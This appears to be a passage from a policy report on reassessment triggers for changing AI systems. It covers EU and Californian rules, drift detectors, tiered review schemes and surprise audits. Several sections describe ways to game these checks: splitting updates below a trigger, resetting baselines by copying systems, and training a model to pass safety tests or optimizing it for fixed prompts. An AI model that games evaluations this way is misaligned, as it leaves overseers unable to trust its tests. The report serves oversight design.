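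Boston Medical Center raised some heart monitor warnings to crisis alarms that required immediate action, and nurses adjusted the limits for individual patients (Linson, 2014, *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*). Audible alarms fell by 89% (Fierce Healthcare, *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*). James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, said staff responded more often because the remaining alarms were all actionable (PatientCareLink, *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*).

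That is one hospital's account of its own program, and changing the settings doesn't always work. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports that new default settings and staff training in another intensive care unit were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

To reduce repeated alarms about a known condition, Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors report only when an irregular heartbeat starts and stops. They also suggest prompting nurses to restore the usual heart-rate limit once a patient's rate comes down. An AI system that scores just above an alert threshold could likewise trigger an alarm after every update. Once a full assessment has found that the system hasn't crossed the capability threshold, the operator could set the next alarm a specified amount above the assessed score. It should also give the new alarm level an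 expiry date so that the change doesn't become permanent.

Finally, the operator can make follow-up mandatory, so that every alarm gets the specified response unless someone outside the product team approves a recorded reason for skipping it. This prevents matching and, in the example, raises A's detection rate from 14% to 90%. It also produces a record of how many alarms were true, which the operator needs to adjust the trigger.

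Mandatory follow-up works only if the operator has enough money and staff. A team with too many assessments to run may do each one badly, much as Anthropic's staff rushed their tests to meet a three-month deadline. An operator that can't investigate all of A's alarms properly should switch to B and publish B's lower sensitivity. If it keeps A and lets staff skip alarms, it will appear to detect 90% of crossings but actually detect far fewer.

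## European and Californian rules on when to reassess

A company that makes reassessment mandatory for itself can later drop the rule, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did with their published numerical testing intervals. A company can't repeal a law itself, but legislators are slow to correct one, and a number that suits today's models may be wrong within a year. The European Union and California therefore rely mostly on words such as "materially" and "substantially", backed by a few fixed deadlines. How sensitive the trigger is depends on who interprets those words and which earlier version they compare the system with.

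### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes two levels of testing.

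The first level consists of "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for rigorous tests. The provider chooses the trigger points for these evaluations in advance and has to justify its choice. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the tools the model can reach. If these evaluations, post-release monitoring or incident reports raise concern, the provider widens the assessment or runs a full one.

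In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The provider has to run a full assessment:

- before it puts the model on the market
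- when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined"
- at least every six months, if the model is among its most capable on the market

After release, reassessment is due at whichever trigger comes first, but the six-month deadline has exceptions. It doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. The first exception is partly circular, because a provider may need an assessment to find out whether its model has changed. The deadline also doesn't cover a provider's older models, so an agent built on one could keep learning for years with no fixed date for another assessment.

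The six-month period runs from the last updated report, so an assessment after an event restarts it. The Code also lets the provider reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. On one reading, a provider that retested only hacking skills after an update could postpone its next test of biological skills. The American rule for small aircraft avoids this problem, because a narrower inspection doesn't restart the annual interval.

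If a provider deliberately makes a material change, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. This rule suits occasional large updates. A provider that released an update every five hours, as Cursor does, would produce about 130 updates during 20 business days of testing, and would have to hold them back or decide that each one was immaterial.

The provider must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that understate the model's ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The first two are also the main factors in the condition for Anthropic's old buffer. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

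According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators gave companies that signed the Code a year to implement it fully. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act's duties for these models. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How strong the grounds must be

The Code doesn't state what probability counts as "reasonable grounds to believe." A cautious lawyer might advise a company to wait to test until a crossing is more likely than not. In the earlier example with ten weeks to the next assessment, testing was worthwhile above a probability of 6.25%. At a probability of 40%, the expected cost of waiting would be $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for testing at once, including the harm from crossings that the test missed.

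The wording supports a more sensitive reading, because the grounds have to undermine the provider's justification for treating the risk as acceptable. Suppose a provider released a model because it estimated a 2% chance of crossing a threshold, and new evidence raises this to 10%. A crossing is still unlikely, but the justification no longer holds.

Providers can also make the standard precise themselves. Each must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and if any of them occurs, that is grounds for an update. A provider could name a score on a particular test, but the Code doesn't require a number, so the condition could also be vague.

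The Code's examples of possible grounds for reassessment include a serious incident involving a similar model and a large improvement in testing methods. Neither is a change in the model itself, so an event trigger that tracks only the system's own scores would miss both.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold determines who counts as the provider, though it could be mistaken for a reassessment trigger. If the original was in the systemic-risk group, the new provider takes on the duty to assess those risks. A company that can't find out or estimate the computing power used to train the original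 uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead.

The rule therefore determines who is responsible for a modified model. It doesn't apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick also concludes in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). For that developer, everything after the start of the main training run counts as the same model, which it must assess continuously. A new version built on the same run isn't legally a new model, so its need for a full assessment depends largely on whether the change is material.

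The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more computing power for a larger model. It set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would fall below it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability.

Training compute is a very poor proxy for changes in capability when a system learns through memory or tools. An agent that improves by saving notes and procedures uses no training compute, so it could improve indefinitely without getting any closer to the threshold. A company that retrained its model every month with 1% of the original compute would take 34 months to pass the one-third threshold, even if all the retraining counted together. Yet researchers have improved an agent's hacking ability by 40% with less than $36 of computing.

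The Code covers some of what the one-third rule misses. It lists added tools and greater computing power during use as examples of material change, and it requires the original provider to monitor how other companies build its model into their products. But that provider may be unable to see the memory of an agent that another company runs.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine the separate rules for such products in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The Act's definition of an AI system includes adaptation after deployment, which they take to cover accumulated memory. It is hard to decide when adaptation that the provider expected becomes a "substantial modification", and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on this. They conclude that an agent whose behavior drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as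 screening job applicants.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

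The framework has to describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, how it reviews those assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified". When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments. It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.

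Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The schedule applies to reporting and not to testing, so a developer that had run no new assessment since its last summary would have nothing new to report.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed these internal assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. If an assessment cost $1 million, the largest fine for skipping it would be no more than the cost of running it. If the state had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the expected fine would be at most $250,000, compared with up to $2.5 million under the original maximum. Bad publicity might deter a company more than the fine does.

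The penalty for breaking one's own framework also discourages developers from making precise commitments. A developer that promises to retest "as appropriate" runs little risk of a penalty, because a breach is harder to show than if it had promised to retest after every 25% gain.

### Small changes and the choice of baseline

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that these rules fit poorly with models that companies use internally. Such models have no customers who need a stable version, so staff can retrain them and connect them to new tools at any time. In their example, a developer assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily throughout February. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, but if the developer judged each change immaterial, it has no duty to disclose anything. Kwon and Casper warn that the quarterly summaries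 that follow may be little more than "periodic snapshots of moving targets", and point out that the state receives no underlying test data to check them against.

The problem can arise even with an exact numerical trigger. Suppose a system gains 10% in capability each month, and the operator must run a full assessment after a gain of 25%.

| Months since full assessment | Capability | Gain on previous month | Gain since full assessment |
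|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 12 | 314 | 10% | 214% |

If the operator compares each month with the one before, the trigger never fires, even though capability more than triples in a year. If it compares each month with the last full assessment, the trigger fires in month three. With a monthly gain g and a trigger level k, this happens in the first whole month n for which

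**n ≥ ln(1 + k)/ln(1 + g)**

Here the right side is 2.3, so the trigger fires at the third monthly check. If the assessment then takes a month and the system keeps improving, the total gain reaches 46% before the operator has a result, so the safety margin has to cover all of that, not just the 25% in the rule.

A calendar trigger limits the damage from a bad baseline. An operator that compared only consecutive months would still have to start a full assessment at the Code's six-month deadline, after a 77% gain, but in California it might never have to start one.

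The European Code supports using the last report as the baseline for judging change, which is the better choice. The provider has to ask whether the justification in that report still holds, and the first exception to the six-month deadline applies only if nothing has changed since the report. A company that compared each update only with the previous one would probably be misreading the Code.

However, the provider makes this judgment itself, and the AI Office may not see the updates that led up to it. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified, so it can choose both the baseline and the threshold.

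A fixed baseline also makes it pointless to split updates to avoid reassessment. A developer could divide a 30% improvement into three steps of about 9%, each below a 25% trigger, but the total since the last full assessment would still be 30%. For this to work, only a full assessment can reset the baseline. Kwon and Casper note that staff can also copy an internal system and adapt the copies for different jobs. Each copy should keep the baseline of the last fully assessed version it came from, because otherwise developers could reset the baseline by copying the system.

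A percentage trigger also needs a scale without a ceiling, such as the length of task a system can complete. If a test has a maximum score of 100 and the system scored 85 at its last full assessment, it can never gain another 25%, because that would require a score of about 106.

### How companies apply the wording

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code and SB 53 into specific triggers for a hypothetical developer. The developer runs lighter evaluations every time effective compute doubles and after each stage of post-training. It also runs them before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. If effective compute grew 35x a year, as Anthropic once estimated, the compute trigger alone would require about five evaluations a year. The developer runs full assessments after material changes, and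 at least every six months for the most capable models.

METR doesn't present this as a recommendation. The draft also leaves a blank for the developer to justify its trigger points, which is the hardest part of the task. The draft lists no trigger for accumulated memory, although a rise in benchmark scores could reveal some of memory's effect.

Companies can turn the same broad standards into quite different triggers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) still listed Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger. Anthropic has since dropped it, and neither the Code nor SB 53 required the company to keep one. Google DeepMind already measures change from the last full assessment, while OpenAI uses automated tests to select models for closer study. These documents are better evidence of which triggers the companies set than of how often they actually retest.

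### Broad standards or fixed numbers

A broad standard can cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. "Materially undermined" applies to a new tool, a better attack method or an agent's memory without any change to the law. Numerical thresholds go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

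Anthropic, which published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, argues for lightweight standards that can change as best practice develops. It has a commercial interest in flexibility, but its experience with rushed three-month tests supports the argument.

A numeric threshold gives providers more legal certainty than a standard like "material" change. The Commission used computing power in its guidelines partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. A provider can calculate whether it has passed the one-third threshold, but it may not learn that a change was "material" until a regulator disagrees with its judgment. The one-third figure still leaves some uncertainty, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

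Companies can game either kind of rule. Kwon and Casper suggest that a limit on total computing use would be hard to evade and easy to verify, but might not track danger closely. Rules based on what a system does would track it better, but regulators would have to rely on companies' own reports. If the trigger is a safety test score, a company might train its model to score well without making it safer.

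Assessments at fixed intervals take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Two assessments a year at $1 million each would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $10 million. The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but they still have to do the assessments. California exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from the framework and the internal-use summaries. This saves them money, but their models could do as much harm as a large company's.

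Discretion is the more serious weakness for a system that changes every day, because a company can defend each small decision while nobody examines the total change. Legislators could address this without choosing a percentage by requiring every developer to publish its own trigger level, measure changes from the last full assessment, and set a deadline for the next one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but its review doesn't have to cover what counts as a substantial modification.

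## Proposed trigger schemes for deployed systems that keep changing

In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed specific triggers to replace legal terms such as "materially". Most of the proposals match the response to the kind of signal, so an operator can react to a small change without running a full assessment. Nobody has yet shown on a real system how sensitive these triggers should be.

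### What outsiders can see

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) measured how much companies disclose when they change a model after release. They call an update silent if it materially affects users' experience and the company doesn't tell the public. Their scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can choose a version that won't change and whether the changelog covers changes in behavior. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, using public documents and ordinary developer accounts. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

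Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the published evaluation. A stable product name doesn't confirm this, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changed the model behind "deepseek-chat" across ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that forbid outside benchmarking or could be read that way.

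One person assigned the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still retest its models carefully in private.

Some evidence on how often served models change comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, in which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly test requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so the true number is unknown.

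### A response for each kind of signal

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What fires it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Re-evaluate the system fully |
| Drift | A large enough shift in behavior on a big set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
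| Component | A change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

They don't give a numerical cut-off for any of these triggers or estimate the scheme's cost. They regard choosing the cut-offs as partly a value judgment, because someone has to decide which behaviors matter.

Under the break-even rule, a cheaper response allows a more sensitive trigger. In the earlier example, a full assessment costs $1 million, detects a crossing with probability 0.8 and averts a $20 million loss if it does. An operator whose only response is a full assessment should ignore any signal that leaves the probability of a crossing, p, below 6.25%.

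Suppose the operator can also run the automated screen from the OpenAI example, which costs $20,000, catches 90% of crossings and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If it runs the screen first and pays for a full assessment only after a positive result, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

0.9 × 0.8 × 20p − (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)) − 0.02 = **13.6p − 0.12**

Going straight to a full assessment gains 16p − 1. Comparing the two gives the best response at each probability.

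| Probability of a crossing after the signal | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9% | Record the change |
| 0.9% to 37% | Run the screen, then a full assessment if the result is positive |
| Above 37% | Start a full assessment at once |

The operator can therefore act on signals about seven times weaker than before, assuming the screen's errors are unrelated to whatever caused the original signal.

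In Abraham and Bucknall's scheme, a drift alarm leads only to new documentation. If a system gains a dangerous skill that the benchmarks don't cover, drift may be the only sign of it, and the provider would document the change without testing for danger. An operator that adopts the scheme should add a short dangerous-capability test after each drift alarm. It should also add an agent's memory to the scheme's list of components.

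*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more gradual scale for models that companies use internally. The trigger is damage to the safety case, the developer's structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. A minor change, such as one new tool, can wait for the next quarterly report. If a change undermines part of the safety case, the developer must send the regulator an update on that part within 14 days. If it significantly undermines the case, the developer must send a comprehensive update by the same deadline. The quarterly report is a backstop for small changes that add up.

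This scheme governs reports rather than tests. Its 14-day deadline is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Code suggests for most evaluations, so a developer that starts testing only when the trigger fires would probably miss it. Delaney and colleagues let developers reuse recent results that are still valid, which helps if the change affected only some of the risks.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that reports prompted by changes could be more informative than periodic ones. But it warns that change-prompted reports could strain a developer's staff, that they rely on developers to monitor themselves, and that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush or misreport.

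### How sensitive a change detector can be

A drift trigger can be very cheap. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services report the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and compared their averages over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with this method cost $0.14 a year, while comparing longer replies costs $146 and repeating a set of algebra questions costs $332.

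The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five small models, with the size of the alteration doubling from one level to the next. The smallest fine-tuning change was a single training step. Averaged over all the alterations, the method gave an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the algebra questions and 67% for the longer replies.

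Many services don't reveal token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the reply are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, which anyone can detect from the replies alone. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the text of replies.

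The cut-off for a detector this sensitive is hard to choose. An hourly check makes 8,760 comparisons a year, so at the usual 5% significance level it would raise about 438 false alarms annually on a model that never changed. The live study had no record of real changes to calibrate against. It used a very strict rule, reporting a change only if the reading was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum. That should keep false alarms rare, but nobody knows how many real changes it missed.

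A change detector also can't distinguish a new dangerous skill from new hardware. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a perfect detector would fire about 1,750 times a year, and almost none of the changes it detected would make crossing a capability threshold noticeably more likely. The detector is more useful for finding changes that nobody recorded. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its models and went undetected for weeks. But a detector would probably miss what an agent learns through memory unless the operator ran the check with the agent's notes loaded.

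### Deadlines that depend on the possible harm

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a scheme for businesses that deploy AI systems, in which each piece of safety evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. The operator must review the evidence when the date arrives or a listed component changes, whichever comes first. The response depends on how large the change is and how heavily the evidence relies on that component.

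| Reliance on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Srivastava gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Replacing the agent's model invalidates the evidence that it can't exceed its refund limit, but not the results of a test of how quickly staff notice a fault, because those don't depend on the model.

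Four activities run in parallel: automated checks, drills in which staff deliberately make safeguards fail, scheduled reviews, and reassessment after an event. How often they happen depends on which of four tiers applies.

| Tier | Automated checks | Human review | Retests of safeguards | Longest authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
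| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

A system that could do severe harm goes into tier 1 if its safeguards are unproven, its evidence is out of date, or harm could occur before anyone detects the problem. Otherwise it goes into tier 2.

Srivastava describes these intervals as illustrative and doesn't derive them from data, but we can check them roughly with the reliability formula. In the running example, the best interval between full assessments is 73 days. If every renewal required a full assessment, the 90-day limit would cost about 2% more than the best interval, and the 180-day limit would cost 44% more. The 180-day limit would be the best choice if proven safeguards cut the harm to about a sixth, so moving a severe danger from tier 1 to tier 2 requires safeguards of roughly that strength.

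The scheme can miss the combined effect of many small patches, as can a rule that compares each update only with the one before. Srivastava acknowledges this and advises operators to set their own cumulative limit.

Srivastava also gives a rule for when there is more work than the staff can handle, a problem break-even analysis couldn't solve. The operator funds work by tier, then by potential harm, then by the number of people exposed. It reserves a share of the budget for random audits and gives managers a list of the work it couldn't fund, instead of quietly moving those items to a lower tier.

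There is no evidence yet that any of this works better than a simpler scheme. Srivastava states seven untested hypotheses, including that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost and that monitoring by tier prevents more harm than monitoring the most frequent failures.

### Fixed dates in quiet and busy years

Some experts doubt that rules should rely on the calendar as much as many do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how often to update risk models, which estimate how AI capabilities could lead to real harm. The participants didn't agree on a frequency, but they generally thought that substantive new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update. They thought that updating by the calendar alone would be too slow during rapid change and wasteful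 when little had changed.

The same argument applies to capability tests, although it wasn't made about them. Suppose an operator assesses its system every 2.4 months, the best interval if there are 0.5 threshold crossings a year.

| | Quiet year | Busy year |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing rate | 0.125 a year | 2 a year |
| Best interval | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Yearly cost at the best interval | $5.0M | $20.0M |
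| Yearly cost at 2.4 months | $6.25M | $25.0M |

The fixed interval costs 25% more than necessary in both years. In dollars, though, reacting too slowly in the busy year costs four times as much as the wasted effort in the quiet one. But an operator can save this money only if it can tell which kind of year it is in. It may need test results to find out, which is a good reason to keep some fixed test dates.

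### Surprise assessments

Event triggers and fixed dates both depend on the assessed company cooperating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have. METR tried this at Anthropic in March, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A second assessment, at OpenAI, took six days on site instead of the planned two.

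Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be present continuously, and they compare four ways of timing assessments where that isn't feasible. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may invite them mainly when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare, for instance by selecting documents or influencing how staff behave.

Event triggers concentrate reassessment on the moments when risk has changed. But only the developer can see many of these events, such as an agent receiving new permissions, so evaluators depend on the developer to notice them, decide that they count as triggers and report them promptly. Some triggers, such as a serious incident, fire only after harm has occurred.

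The fourth option is an unannounced check, as in nuclear safeguards and the inspection of food and drug factories. Surprise makes it harder to prepare for the check but lengthens the average detection lag. Suppose evaluators carry out five assessments a year on average. The average lag between a threshold crossing and the next assessment is 0.1 years if the dates are evenly spaced, but 0.2 years if an assessment is equally likely at every moment. The lag is longer with random dates because some gaps between assessments are short and others long, and a crossing is more likely to fall in a long one.

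In general, if gaps between assessments have mean μ and variance σ², the average lag is

**(μ/2) × (1 + σ²/μ²)**

Even spacing has no variance, which leaves μ/2. For completely random dates, σ equals μ, so the lag doubles.

Charnock and colleagues describe a less extreme version, in which the developer knows that a check may come within an agreed period but not when. In the table, this means one randomly chosen date in each 0.2-year period.

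| Timing of five assessments a year | Average lag | Longest lag | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | $5.0M |
| One random date in each period | 1.4 months | 4.8 months | $5.8M |
| Completely random | 2.4 months | No limit | $10.0M |

If test dates were completely random, about one threshold crossing in seven would go unnoticed for more than 4.8 months. The extra $5 million a year in harm comes from making the dates unpredictable, and testing more often reduces it only a little.

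Surprise assessments are worth the added lag if developers given notice could hide enough crossings. Suppose an unannounced assessment has an 80% chance of detecting a crossing. Completely random dates then give a shorter average lag than evenly spaced ones only if advance notice would cut that chance below 57%. With one random date per period, the cutoff rises to about 76%. This second scheme therefore keeps much of the benefit of surprise while adding little lag, although a developer assessed early in a period knows it won't be assessed again until the next one begins.

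Unannounced visits can also be disruptive, since the developer may have to make staff available at short notice or interrupt a large training run. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise may add little when the thing being checked is hard to manipulate. An operator could therefore save copies of its learning agent at random moments, including its memory and tools, and let evaluators test the copies later. This would avoid the disruption, but the wait for testing would add to the lag.

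### Testing a trigger before relying on it

To set any of these triggers, an operator needs to know how often the trigger catches real gains in dangerous capability, how often it fires when there is no such gain, and how much each response costs. Ordinary operation provides little of this information because systems rarely cross capability thresholds.

An operator could measure a trigger's sensitivity using altered models like those Chauvin and colleagues built. It could take isolated copies of its system, raise their hazardous skills by known amounts through fine-tuning, better tools or a richer memory, and check how large a gain has to be before the trigger fires. It should also test harmless changes of similar size, such as a new writing style, because a trigger that fires equally often on both kinds of change doesn't distinguish between them.

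The number of copies needed depends on the sensitivity being claimed. Srivastava uses a standard formula: after n catches and no misses, the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Eleven catches out of eleven are enough to support a sensitivity of 75%, the figure in the earlier example of a combined scheme, while 99% would take 299 out of 299.

Fully assessing all 11 copies to confirm their capabilities could cost $11 million in total. In that example, a trigger with 75% sensitivity saved at most $4.6 million a year, so recovering the cost of the assessments would take more than two years. An operator can save money by using older models that it has already assessed.

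Replay is a better way to measure false alarms. The operator runs the trigger on stored past versions in release order and counts the alarms that later assessments didn't bear out. At Cursor's pace, the trigger in the combined scheme would have to fire falsely on fewer than 0.26% of updates to stay below the break-even figure of 4.6 false alarms a year. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,140 updates without a false alarm, or eight months of history.

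Replay requires the operator to have kept each version exactly as it ran, including its prompts, tools and memory. Preserving a model this way is feasible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available.

Drills can test the people who respond to alarms. Srivastava recommends slipping known errors into a reviewer's normal workload, then counting the errors the reviewer misses and the sound decisions the reviewer wrongly rejects. An operator could similarly mix a few artificial capability alarms in with the real ones to see whether staff follow them up, which would also reveal any alarm fatigue.

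Estimates of the harm from a missed threshold crossing are harder to test. The workshop participants noted that nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophes against a record of past ones. They suggested validating parts of a risk model instead, for example by running a controlled trial to measure how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task.

A trigger can also become less reliable once people know how it works. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimize for a fixed set of test prompts while the system's behavior changes on other prompts. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. For the same reason, an operator should hide some of its altered copies from the team that chooses the cut-off.
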